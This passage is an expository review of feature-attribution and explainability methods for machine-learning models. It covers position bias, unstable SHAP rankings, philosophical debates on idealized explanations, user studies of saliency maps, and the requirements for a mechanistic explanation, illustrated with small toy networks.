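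If a method had no preference for position, its top choices would be spread evenly over the 20 positions. Kamp and colleagues measured the distance from an even spread on a scale from 0 to 1. On sequences of full stops and commas, the plain gradient scored 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.11 and 0.16. ModernBERT, the newer model, had a lower average position bias than BERT on two of the three artificial datasets and an equal one on the third, but its average bias towards particular words was higher on all three.

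In all six combinations of model and artificial dataset, the method that differed most from the others also had the strongest position bias. This gives some support for distrusting a method that disagrees with the rest. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the two removal measures for text, were close to zero for every method and did not detect the gradient's bias.

Kamp and colleagues attribute the bias of these outlying methods to the methods themselves. The models could also be partly responsible, because a network can respond strongly to its first word even when that word carries no information about the label. A steep slope at that word would then correctly reflect the network's behavior. But the methods disagreed on the same trained models, so the choice of method affects which position looks important. Someone who sees the first word of a prompt highlighted should try moving it before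 concluding that its meaning mattered.

### When equally good models disagree

An attribution can also change when the method stays the same and the model changes. For *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana B (2026) trained four tree-based models and one linear model on each of 24 datasets. Their average accuracies ranged from 79.2% to 82.7%. The study compared the SHAP rankings of every pair of models, using only inputs on which all five models gave the same verdict.

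In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the correlation between the two rankings was below 0.5. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and the linear one. In the COMPAS data, one of the tree models and the linear model rated some of the same defendants high-risk, but the main factor was prior convictions for the tree model and age for the linear model.

One explanation is that trees can represent interactions between features, while a linear model has to approximate them by spreading weight over individual features. Part of the gap may come from the software, since the study calculated exact SHAP values for the trees but estimated them from samples for the linear model. With LIME, the gap between the two kinds of pair shrank from 0.26 to 0.08.

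Thackshanaramana B puts most weight on a further experiment in which models of the same kind, trained on identical data with different random seeds, had perfectly matching rankings. That may show very little, because the experiment may have compared a model with itself. It used XGBoost, a tree program that Caraker and colleagues found produces identical models from every seed unless it samples rows or columns at random.

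With random sampling switched on, retraining can reverse a ranking. Caraker and colleagues prove that when features overlap, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking is faithful if it puts feature j above feature k whenever j has the larger attribution in the model, stable if it stays the same for every retrained model, and complete if it has no ties. Suppose j and k carry much the same information, so that some trained models rely more on j and others more on k. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say j, and a stable ranking must keep j first even for the models that rely more on k. But a ranking faithful to those models would put k first, so a ranking that is both faithful and complete must change with retraining.

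To see how often this happens, they trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one pair of correlated features, more than 10% of the models reversed the usual order. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. Datasets with many features have more chances to qualify, and the rate was 35% for those with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. The survey ranked features by their average importance over many inputs, not by their importance to a single verdict.

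Correlation between two features does not by itself make their ranking unstable. In data from the lender Lending Club, a borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much as credit history, and no correlated pair had an unstable ranking. In a breast cancer dataset, two measurements of tumour size had a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance. One ranked above the other in 52% of the models and below it in 48%.

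Explanations of individual verdicts can be unstable too. Caraker and colleagues simulated a lender with 25 retrained models and several overlapping kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. For 43.2% of 6,602 rejected applicants, the top reason for the rejection depended on which model was used.

Each of these attributions may still be correct. Suppose a lender's data contain income twice, once from payslips and once from tax returns, and the two figures always match. One model uses only the payslip figure and another uses only the tax figure. They give every applicant in the data the same verdict, yet a correct attribution gives all the credit to the payslip in the first model and to the tax return in the second. Changing one figure and running both models would confirm this. But it would be wrong to conclude from the first model that payslips predict default and tax returns don't.

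Caraker and colleagues propose averaging SHAP values over many retrained models, which helps with that second kind of conclusion. In the income example, the average would give each figure about half the credit, correctly showing that the data do not favour either. But it would be wrong about the model that reads only payslips. If that model rejected an applicant because of an error on her payslip, the average would attribute half of the rejection to a tax return the model never used.

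## Whether an inaccurate map can still give understanding

Averaged attributions can be wrong about individual models, and LIME's linear formula is wrong for some inputs whenever the model isn't linear. Some researchers think people should therefore stop relying on such explanations when a lot depends on the verdict. Others point out that scientists regularly use false models to explain things.

### Rudin's argument

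The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for stopping. By an "explanation", Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, means a second, simpler model that imitates an opaque one. Her argument has four steps:

1. An explanation that matched everything the original model computes would be equal to the original model.
2. Nobody would then need the original, because the explanation could replace it.
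3. So an explanation worth having alongside the original must be wrong about it for some inputs.
4. A user who can't tell which inputs those are can't trust the explanation, and so can't trust the model because of it.

If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, for example, it is wrong in one case out of ten. A judge deciding one defendant's case doesn't know whether the explanation is wrong in that case.

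Rudin adds that even perfect agreement would not be enough. In the data she discusses, age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a rule that mentions race could predict a model's output quite accurately even if the model used only age and criminal history. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear formula to COMPAS and concluded that COMPAS depended on race, but Rudin thinks the formula didn't justify that conclusion. She would rather call such formulas "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

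The first step holds for explanations of a whole model, but explaining one verdict requires less. The gradient's formula for network B matches B exactly over a range of inputs, though not everywhere. The same can happen in any network built from ReLUs, because such a network is made of linear pieces, but the range may be too small to include an input with a different verdict. A user with access to the model can also run it on the input being explained and check whether the explanation gives the same verdict. This removes some of the doubt about the tenth case, but not the worry about race, because two formulas can give the same verdict using different features.

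She objects that saliency maps leave out too much. In one of her examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same on a photograph of a dog. Researchers often print only the map for the correct class, which hides the problem. Such a map can still be accurate. The gradient of network A at (1, 1) is (0, 0), and it misleads only a reader who takes it to mean that neither warning sign mattered.

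Rudin recommends using models that people can read in the first place. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. That is a good reason not to buy COMPAS, but it doesn't help a defendant whom COMPAS has already scored.

### The ideal gas

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts that LIME's formula works differently from the network and sometimes disagrees with it, but argues that it can still give significant understanding. The ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure and volume to its amount and temperature, is also inaccurate because it treats the molecules as if they never interacted. Students who learn it still understand gases better than they did before.

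Some useful models are much further from the truth. A vampire bat that has fed will regurgitate blood for one that hasn't. Biologists explain how this habit could evolve by modelling it as a repeated game in which bats do better in the long run by returning favours. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. These assumptions leave out chance and sex, which matter in real bats, to make the effect of returning favours easier to see.

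Fleisher finds the same benefits in LIME. Its formula is simple enough to work out by hand. It greys out patches of a photograph to show that they made no important difference. It also focuses on small changes to the input, which are the ones a loan applicant is most likely to be able to make. Fleisher admits that anyone can invent a simple model that is plainly false, so he counts these benefits only if the model also predicts well.

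Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, had already proposed that the goal should be understanding rather than explanation. Explanations in science have to be true, and he thinks nobody can give a true explanation of a deep network's individual decisions. An account can be partly false and still give understanding. Understanding also depends on the audience, since a doctor or parole officer will never know what a computer scientist knows. He adds that trust depends on a person's goals and appetite for risk as well as on any explanation.

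Páez's case for giving up on truth is weaker than his case for considering the audience. He cites the randomness in how engineers select data and train and evaluate networks. But after training, a classifier normally gives the same output for the same photograph, by a calculation that anyone with the weights can repeat. A true account of the verdict therefore exists. People can't follow it, which is a reason to simplify it, and some simplifications keep more of the truth than others.

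### Knowing where the model fails

The ideal gas law is safe to use because physicists know when it goes wrong. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 27°C in a 24-litre container, it gives a pressure within 1% of that from the van der Waals equation, which allows for the molecules' size and attraction. In a half-litre container, the pressure it gives is about 25% too high by the same comparison. A chemist can look up which case applies. Someone who receives a LIME chart usually sees a few coefficients, with no indication of when they are unreliable.

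Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) also compare these methods to scientific models in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, but they are less hopeful than Fleisher. They think an approximation can explain reliably only if its users know where it is accurate, where it fails and where nobody has checked. Engineers can learn this and use the approximation to answer their own what-if questions. A rejected applicant usually can't learn this, and may mistake a rough local formula for an account of how the model works.

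They illustrate the danger with someone who takes a creature for a bee because it has six legs and four wings. If she learns it has only three wings, she will still think it is a bee that might have lost one. If she learns it has two, she may decide it is a fly. She would call it a spider only if it had eight legs and no wings. No single weight for "wings" can describe her reasoning, because the effect of missing wings depends on how many are missing and on how many legs the creature has.

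Fleisher concedes that LIME and SHAP often disagree, that people can manipulate some methods, and that successful uses may be rare for now. He argues that nothing rules out success in principle. This answers Rudin's claim that an inaccurate explanation can't be trusted, but it provides no way to tell whether a particular map deserves trust.

### Sullivan's criteria

Sullivan's *SIDEs* (2024) tries to separate idealizations from deceptive explanations, which is what its name stands for. She compares the gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute built in 2021. To save computing time, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. It therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the institute later removed the shortcut. Both models contain deliberate falsehoods, but the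 shortcut distorted what people wanted to know, which was how much each source contributed.

Sullivan asks researchers to check an explanation method in four stages:

- **Purpose:** what the explanation is for, such as understanding the model or helping someone get a better decision.
- **Practice:** what kind of simplification the method uses, and why it suits that purpose.
- **Ideals and rules:** what the simplification must preserve, and a test of whether it does.
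- **Presentation:** whether users understand the explanation's purpose and limits.

The method succeeds if it meets the standard at each stage and the stages fit together. For feature importance methods, she takes "minimalist" idealisation as a working assumption. Under this practice, which she takes from the philosopher Michael Strevens, a model may distort only what makes no difference to the outcome. For example, the gas law can ignore interactions between molecules at low pressure, because they hardly affect the result.

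She offers possible tests of whether an explanation e is minimalist about a model b. The "map" rule requires the two to give the same output for every input:

b(x) = e(x) for every x

The "elimination" rule concerns a single verdict. If X is the full set of features, removing any set Y that the explanation counts as irrelevant must leave the verdict unchanged:

b(X − Y) = b(X)

A weaker version of either rule requires only that it hold with a probability above some threshold.

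LIME and SHAP do not pass the map rule. Sullivan cites a comparison in which the best method approached 85% agreement with the original model and LIME often scored lower. She doubts that even 80% would be enough to find causes. She knew of no experiment that tested elimination, but researchers have built classifiers whose most important feature LIME and SHAP failed to reveal. She concludes that these methods risk distorting the features that make the difference.

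We can try elimination on network A at (1, 1) if removing a sign means setting it to 0. Occlusion gives (0, 0), which marks both signs as irrelevant, but removing both flips the verdict, so occlusion fails. Integrated Gradients gives (0.5, 0.5), which marks neither as irrelevant, so there is nothing to remove and it passes automatically, as would a map that highlighted every pixel of a photograph. Minimalism also requires as few difference-makers as possible, and Integrated Gradients does badly here because it credits both signs when either is enough.

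One of Sullivan's remedies is to use several simplified models together, as chemists do with two theories of molecular bonds that make incompatible assumptions. The small networks show how this could help, since occlusion can distinguish A from B when Integrated Gradients can't. Using several methods can also make manipulation harder, since attacks designed for LIME did not work on SHAP. But someone has to decide how to combine conflicting results, and several explanations at once may confuse non-engineers.

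Another possibility is that these methods use a new kind of idealisation. Scientific models usually leave out local details to show a general pattern, whereas LIME distorts the general pattern to describe one small region. Sullivan insists that researchers would have to justify this practice, not just declare it legitimate.

Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer to show people a changed input that would have got a different verdict, because anyone with the model can compute the result exactly. Sullivan replies that choosing which change to show is also a simplification. A lender might tell an applicant to pay off her debts even though her race had counted for more in the refusal. The advice could help her get the loan and still hide the main reason she was refused.

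### Whether people can predict the model

Fleisher holds that understanding a verdict includes being able to use the explanation. Someone who understands why a classifier labeled a picture "horse" should therefore be better at predicting how it will label other pictures.

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested this on 64 people with technical backgrounds. They predicted whether a classifier would report a cat, or a horse, in each of 14 new photographs. For each photograph, they saw 12 similar examples with the classifier's results, including misses and false alarms. Half the participants also saw LRP maps of the examples.

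People with maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without, and the difference was barely statistically significant. The classifier reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, so always answering "yes" would have scored 71%. The participants had no way of knowing this, but their lower scores show how far they were from a working knowledge of the classifier.

The maps had a much larger effect on what people said mattered. Among people who saw maps, 83.9% of the features they named were parts or attributes of the animal or things attached to it, such as legs, fur or a saddle, compared with 54.6% among people without maps. The rest were general properties such as background, colour or contrast. A map can't highlight the contrast of a whole picture, so the maps may have drawn attention away from something the classifier used.

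In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 members of the public an image with a classifier's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Some participants also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training images with that label. One of the heatmaps came from a program that finds the most prominent object in a picture without using the classifier. Another came from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small part of the image that gives the label the highest score.

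| Shown in addition to the label and confidence | Correct on everyday images | Correct on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Prominent-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Two thirds of the labels were wrong, many because the researchers had altered the image to fool the classifier. On everyday images, the three heatmaps did not differ significantly. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered images and reweighted the rest to match the original dataset, people with any of the heatmaps beat the classifier alone by about six to eight percentage points. But the prominent-object map helped about as much as the others, so the benefit may not have come from learning anything about the classifier.

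The similar images worked best on everyday objects. In one case, the classifier labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet", and the three real lorikeets had blue and orange plumage that the bird in the picture lacked. This difference helps a person identify the bird but doesn't explain the classifier's mistake. With dog breeds, where most people couldn't see the relevant differences, people were significantly less accurate when shown either the similar images or extremal perturbation than when shown only the classifier's confidence.

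An explanation can be perfectly faithful to a model and still not help people understand it. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) asked 796 people which of two models would predict Airbnb prices more accurately. Each person saw charts of feature importance from SHAP, from one of two kinds of linear model, or from random numbers. The linear models' charts showed their own weights, so they had the fidelity Rudin wants. People chose correctly 50.9% and 54.2% of the time with these charts, 61.6% with SHAP and 54.8% with random numbers. SHAP's advantage over random numbers was 9 points on a version of the data with extra features, many of them empty, and 3 points on the other version. The task was hard and unusual, so the results are only weak evidence about other uses of linear models.

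### Attributions in words

Language models can also explain their answers in sentences. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compares such explanations with attributions written out in words. Hong and Roth gave three small language models 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same passage. A fourth model, GPT-5-mini, was given a model's answer to one question and predicted that model's answer to the other, with and without an explanation of the first answer. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

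| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence in the passage | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Attribution rewritten as fluent prose | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Model's own reason, given after its answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning before its answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Naming a sentence helped but naming a single word did not, which counts against heatmaps that shade individual words. Fluent prose added very little.

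The step-by-step reasoning helped most, but not mainly by revealing how the particular model worked. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points to predictions of Llama's own answers and an average of 18.2 points to predictions of the other two models' answers. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, and the predictor correctly expected the model to give no founding date for the Eastern office. That fact about the passage would help predict any model that reads carefully. Hong and Roth leave open how closely a language model's predictions match the predictions people could make from the same explanations.

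### Feeling that one understands

A map can make people more confident in a model without telling them anything about it. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an experiment by Lai and Tan in which highlighted words increased people's trust in a model's predictions even when the words were random. Nguyen and colleagues found that people tended to accept the classifier's label more often when they saw an explanation, except when the explanation was the prominent-object map. The students in Yin and Neubig's study found contrastive erasure maps much more useful than ordinary ones, but their guesses hardly improved.

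Correct predictions can be misleading too. Someone who assumes that a model is always right will predict a 95% accurate classifier correctly 95% of the time without knowing anything about how it works. Predicting the classifier's mistakes is therefore a better test. In Alqaraawi and colleagues' study, participants expected the classifier to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in 42.9%. Across the conditions with and without maps, they predicted its behaviour correctly for 79.4% of the animals it found, 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of the animals it missed. Their confidence was about the same whether or not they had seen a map, averaging "slightly confident".

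## What a mechanistic explanation must contain

Someone could predict all of a model's verdicts without knowing how the model reaches them. Network C calculates x₁ + (1 − x₁)x₂. Its mirror image, C′, calculates x₂ + (1 − x₂)x₁. Both formulas multiply out to x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, so the two networks give every payment the same score. But when a payment has both warning signs, C takes its whole score from the first sign and C′ takes it from the second. For philosophers who think that explanations describe mechanisms, the two verdicts have different explanations.

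### Processes, interactions and parts

Salmon proposed a causal-mechanical account of explanation in 1984. As Woodward summarises it, explaining an outcome means citing some portion of the causal processes and interactions that led to it. A ball in flight is a process because it keeps its characteristics over time, and its collision with a window is an interaction because it lastingly changes both the ball and the window. Salmon was stricter than Fleisher about idealised models. He thought explanations based on the ideal gas law were at best seriously defective, because they cite no causes.

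Salmon (1997) recalls that he had used the ability to carry a mark as the test of a causal process. If someone scratches a ball in flight, the scratch is still there when the ball lands. A spot of white light sweeping along a wall fails the test, because red film stuck to one part of the wall turns the spot red only while it crosses the film.

The signals in a network can carry marks too. At (1, 1), C's gate, 1 − x₁, equals 0. If we lower x₂ to 0.9, the gate multiplies the change by 0, and nothing after the gate changes. If we lower x₁ to 0.9, the change reaches the final sum, where the first term falls from 1 to 0.9 and the second rises from 0 to 0.1, so the sum stays at 1.

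Hitchcock, in *Salmon on Explanatory Relevance*, objects that a web of processes and interactions does not show which of their features are relevant. For example, a billiard cue gives the ball both momentum and a smear of blue chalk. The ball carries both to the pocket, but only the momentum explains why it went in.

Machamer, Darden and Craver thought that Salmon's account also left out what biologists know about how things work. Their paper *Thinking About Mechanisms* (2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". Entities are the parts, and activities are what the parts do. For example, when one nerve cell signals to another, it releases molecules that diffuse across a gap, bind to receptors and change the second cell's electrical charge. A complete description has no gaps between start and finish, so if nobody can name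 the activity that an arrow in a diagram stands for, part of the explanation is missing. A heatmap links the pixels to the verdict but doesn't show any of the activities in between.

Biologists also need a way to tell which parts belong to a mechanism. Craver proposed a test, which *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich) restates and revises. A part belongs if changing what it does can change what the whole does, and changing what the whole does can change what the part does. For example, a roundworm backs away when a researcher touches it on the head. Certain touch neurons belong to the mechanism because they fire when the worm reacts, and interfering with them alters the reaction. In a classifier, a unit that becomes active for every horse photograph but feeds into no class score would pass only the second half of the test.

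Critics called the test incoherent because the neuron's firing is part of the worm's reaction, not a separate event that changing the reaction could affect. Craver and colleagues reply that the test was always meant as a standard of evidence, not a definition. In their revised version, experimenters change the mechanism's input, such as the touch on the head, and a part belongs to the mechanism if it lies on a causal path between input and output. This version suits networks because an engineer can set the input and any internal value exactly.

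### Which warning sign acted

Sometimes either of two causes would have been enough to produce an outcome. This is overdetermination if both act, and pre-emption if one acts and prevents the other from doing so. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) discusses a well-known case of pre-emption. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, but we would ordinarily still say that Suzy broke it.

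When the warning signs can only be 0 or 1, networks A and C give the same score on all four inputs. At (1, 1), A's verdict is overdetermined. A adds the two signs to get 2, cuts the total to 1 and treats both signs alike. In C, the first sign pre-empts the second, because x₁ = 1 closes the gate and x₂ then contributes nothing.

No method that uses only inputs and outputs can show this. If the inputs can take values between 0 and 1, such a method can distinguish A from C, because only A flags a payment at (0.25, 0.25). But it can't distinguish C from C′. The gradient, occlusion, LIME, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give C and C′ identical numbers, because they depend only on the score the network gives each input. One of the axioms behind Integrated Gradients requires this. *A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation* (2011) makes the opposite point, that two equivalent functions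 need not have the same causes. LRP can do better because it uses the network's internal values. The two terms in C's final sum are 1 and 0, so LRP passes the whole score back to x₁.

Halpern and Pearl draw a similar conclusion about the bottle. If a model of the story includes only the two throws and the shattering, Suzy and Billy play the same role, and both count as causes. The model needs another variable for whether Billy's rock hits the intact bottle, which happens only if he throws and Suzy's rock has not already hit it. C's second term, (1 − x₁)x₂, is such a variable. They argue that we can claim one cause acted and the other did not only if the model contains a variable whose value depends on which one acted. In a murder trial, this variable might be the side on which the bullet entered.

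*Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) describes a simple test that uses such a variable. We hold everything off the suspected path at its actual value, then change the suspected cause. In C at (1, 1), the second term's actual value is 0. If we hold it there and lower x₁ to 0, the score falls to 0 and the verdict flips, so x₁ was a cause. Lowering x₂ never flips the verdict, whatever else we hold at its actual value. In A, neither sign passes the test alone, because the other still contributes 1. An algorithm in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) automatically finds what to hold fixed in the bottle story, and identifies Suzy's throw but not Billy's as an actual cause.

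Halpern and Pearl's own definition also allows us to set other variables to values they did not have, within limits. In A, if we imagine the second sign absent, the verdict depends on the first, and vice versa, so each sign counts as a cause. They apply this to two arsonists who each drop a match in a forest. Each match counts as a cause of the fire whether one would have been enough, as in A, or both were needed, as in B. But the explanations differ. One match is a reasonable explanation if it was enough alone, but if both were needed, an investigator told of only one would still be looking for the rest.

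Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, warns that researchers who remove one component of a network at a time will miss redundant causes. Pre-emption occurs in language models, where "backup heads" take over when researchers disable other components. Mueller knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and thought that components with similar effects usually add to one another, which makes each of them detectable. Mueller also suggests that removing one component at a time will at least find the cause that pre-empted the other, but this works only when the backup doesn't fully make up for the loss. In C, removing x₁ opens the gate and x₂ supplies the same score, so the method misses x₁.

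### Six requirements for one verdict

These cases and the earlier ones about foils and inaccurate models suggest six requirements for a mechanistic explanation of a single verdict. C is small enough to meet all six.

| Requirement | Network C's verdict at (1, 1) |
|---|---|
| Internal variables with stated meanings | The gate, 1 − x₁, is the room that the first sign leaves below the maximum score. The backup, (1 − x₁)x₂, is what the second sign adds. |
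| The steps from input to output | C subtracts x₁ from 1, multiplies the result by x₂, adds x₁ and compares the total with 0.5. |
| The active route on this input | x₁ goes straight to the final sum and supplies 1. The gate is 0, so the backup supplies 0. |
| Interventions that confirm each step | Setting x₁ to 0 changes the gate to 1. Setting only the gate to 1 raises the score to 2. With the backup held at 0, lowering x₁ to 0.4 lowers the score to 0.4. |
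| The share of the behaviour left out | None, because the formula is exact. |
| A foil | "Flag" rather than "no flag", which would have needed a score below 0.5. |

In a trained network, the meanings are much harder to establish. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the internal pattern that carries information from what the pattern is about. Going from "unit 212 was active" to "the network detected a watermark" therefore requires evidence. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives three tests, adapted from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. If unit 212 represents the watermark, its activity should track whether a watermark is present. Erasing that information should make the network worse at its task. And copying the unit's activity from a watermarked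 photograph into the run for an unmarked one should make the network respond as if the watermark were there.

Researchers have to test the whole chain as well as each step, because dependence does not always pass from one end to the other. Mueller gives the example of a boulder that rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder. C behaves the same way at (1, 1). The gate depends on x₁ and the score depends on the gate, but changing x₁ leaves the score at 1.

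For most networks, some of the behaviour will remain unexplained, and an explanation should state how much. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a saying among researchers that nobody can interpret a network outright, only to a given level of precision. They add that the researcher must also choose how to measure precision. The foil suggests a suitable measure, which is how much of the verdict's lead over the foil the explanation accounts for. For the horse photograph, "horse" led "cow" by 2. If a route through a watermark detector supplies 1.5 of that lead, it explains most of why "horse" beat "cow". If it supplies 0.2, most of the lead comes from elsewhere, even if the explanation describes every step of the route correctly.

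Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a mechanistic explanation by four conditions. It must concern the network itself and not the software around it, refer to things that really exist in the network, trace the causes from start to finish without gaps, and be falsifiable. They also want its intermediate values to match the network's at each layer. The formula for C′ predicts every output of C but fails this last condition, because its gate has a different value from C's whenever x₁ and x₂ differ.

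Their conditions overlap with most of the table, but they want to explain how a network behaves over a whole range of inputs, so they don't ask which route was active on one input or what the foil was. The restriction to the network itself also matters for language models. Suppose a model gives "barking" a probability of 0.6, and the software around it then picks that word at random. A mechanistic explanation in their sense can account for the probability, but not for why the software picked that word.

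In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza focuses more on how researchers find mechanisms. They divide the network into candidate parts, work out which part performs which operation, and then try to rebuild the mechanism from what they have learned. A team at OpenAI did this for the curve detectors in an image classifier. They set the weights of a blank network by hand, and the resulting curve detectors closely resembled the trained ones. Rabiza thinks saliency methods can help divide up a network but may not provide complete mechanistic explanations by themselves. Rebuilding is a demanding check, but knowing how a network detects curves doesn't explain why it labelled one photograph "horse". Explaining that label would require showing that the curve detectors were active on that photograph and helped "horse" score higher than the competing label.

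Williams and colleagues doubt that networks have a single true decomposition, because mechanisms in biology contain smaller mechanisms and researchers choose the level that suits their purpose. We might explain the horse verdict by a watermark detector or by the units that make it up, and both explanations could be correct. But if the first warning sign pre-empted the second in one explanation and the reverse happened in another, the two contradict each other, and choosing a different level does not resolve the contradiction.

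### Whether the full computation is enough

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2021) would consider most of these requirements unnecessary. They hold that the full computation already explains the output, however hard it is to understand. Buijsman's *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* quotes their description of a network that reads mammograms, in which they call the operations in each layer causal processes and the signals between layers causal interactions. Citing these would satisfy Salmon's account because they lead to the output.

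An account can be true and still be hard to read. A full record of the computation meets several requirements better than most explanations do, because it includes every step and anyone can test a step by changing a number and rerunning the rest. C's record fits on one line and explains its verdict well.

For larger networks, however, a complete record of the computation contains the facts an explanation needs but doesn't separate them from the facts that didn't matter. A language model with eight billion weights might perform about eight billion multiplications for each token. Hitchcock's objection applies because the record includes irrelevant details, like the chalk, along with relevant ones, like the momentum. The record also doesn't specify what the internal numbers mean or which foil to compare the verdict with. It can even mislead, as the trace of the automaton that accepted "bbbbb"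 did.

A mechanistic explanation doesn't have to include every level of detail. Rabiza notes that explanations usually stop at parts that researchers in a field regard as unproblematic. For a network, addition and multiplication are sensible places to stop, because the voltages in the chip would add nothing to an explanation of most verdicts.

### Whether a network has causes inside it

Buijsman's deeper objection is that networks are mathematical objects and explanations of them are not causal. A trained network is software, which he regards as an abstract specification that many computers can carry out. Each computer contains causes and effects, but he denies that the network does. He concludes that Salmon's account does not apply directly to the network.

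Buijsman still thinks that outputs have explanations. If the input had been different, the output could have been different too, and Woodward's conditions for an intervention still make sense without the word "cause". But equations have no direction, so the flagpole problem returns. For example, some methods calculate the nearest input that would get a chosen verdict, which makes the input seem to depend on the output. Buijsman takes the direction from the order in which any computer must carry out the steps. Changing a value affects only later steps, so overwriting the output does not change the input.

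Most of the six requirements still hold if we replace "causes" with "depends on". The active route is a harder test for Buijsman's view. C and C′ compute the same function, so if a network were nothing more than its function, there would be no fact about which warning sign pre-empted the other. Buijsman's order of execution provides that fact, because C calculates its gate from x₁ and C′ from x₂. The explanation must therefore be about the algorithm, whether we call its steps causes or operations. It can also be wrong about a particular run, for example if a compiler multiplied out C's formula beforehand, so that no gate existed in that run.

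Buijsman suspects that a mechanistic account of networks would be much like Woodward's. That seems right if researchers can intervene on internal values, as in the test that held C's second term at 0. If they can change only the inputs, the two accounts differ, because no change to the inputs distinguishes C from C′.

Rabiza accepts that networks lack the physical detail of a complete mechanism and suggests treating explanations of them as "mechanism sketches", which deliberately omit that detail. The omission rarely matters, because the same calculation can run on different hardware. It would matter if, for example, a self-driving car's computer recognised a pedestrian correctly but too late.

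### Models that add up their attributions

In some models, the attribution is the mechanism, or at least its last step. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to a constant:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Suppose a lender's model calculates 0.1 + 0.5 × income + 0.3 × savings, with both features on a scale from 0 to 1, and approves applicants who score at least 0.5. An applicant with an income of 0.4 and savings of 0.2 scores 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.06 = 0.36, so the lender rejects her. Gradient times input gives 0.2 for income and 0.06 for savings, the same numbers the model added to the constant. Together with the constant, the weights and the threshold, these numbers meet all six requirements. The features have plain meanings, the only steps are multiplying, adding and comparing, no gate can block a feature, and nothing is missing. They also explain why the lender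 rejected her rather than approving her, because they show that savings of 1 would have raised her score to 0.6, above the threshold.

An additive model replaces each product with a curve, so the score is b + s₁(x₁) + s₂(x₂) and so on. The curve for age, for instance, might rise until 50 and then fall. A feature's attribution is the height of its curve at the applicant's value, which is the amount the model adds to the score. An applicant who wants to know what the score would be at another age also needs the curve, because the attribution gives its height only at their current age.

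Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, try to give neural networks the same property. They call an explanation aligned if the attributions are part of the model, produce the score directly through a simple operation, and apply to features that people can interpret. Even a linear model can fall short if it has too many features to read. Their networks, called PiNets, calculate

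score = a + π₁(x)z₁ + π₂(x)z₂ + …

A neural network takes the whole input x and produces a coefficient πᵢ(x) for each interpretable feature zᵢ, such as a pixel. The model then multiplies each feature by its coefficient and adds up the results. Each input gets its own linear formula, which the model actually uses to calculate the score.

One test of PiNets used simple images of squares, circles and triangles, and the task was to detect whether an image contained a triangle. In one version, the part of the network that produces the coefficients was too simple to handle shapes. This version still classified the images accurately, but its maps found the triangles hardly better than chance. The maps were aligned, because the coefficients added up to the right scores, but they made no sense to a viewer. Versions with a more suitable design produced maps that located the triangles, and did so more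 accurately than Grad-CAM before thresholds were adjusted. Showing the network the correct maps for only 25 training images, about 3% of the total, improved its maps substantially. Training took about twice as long as for an ordinary network.

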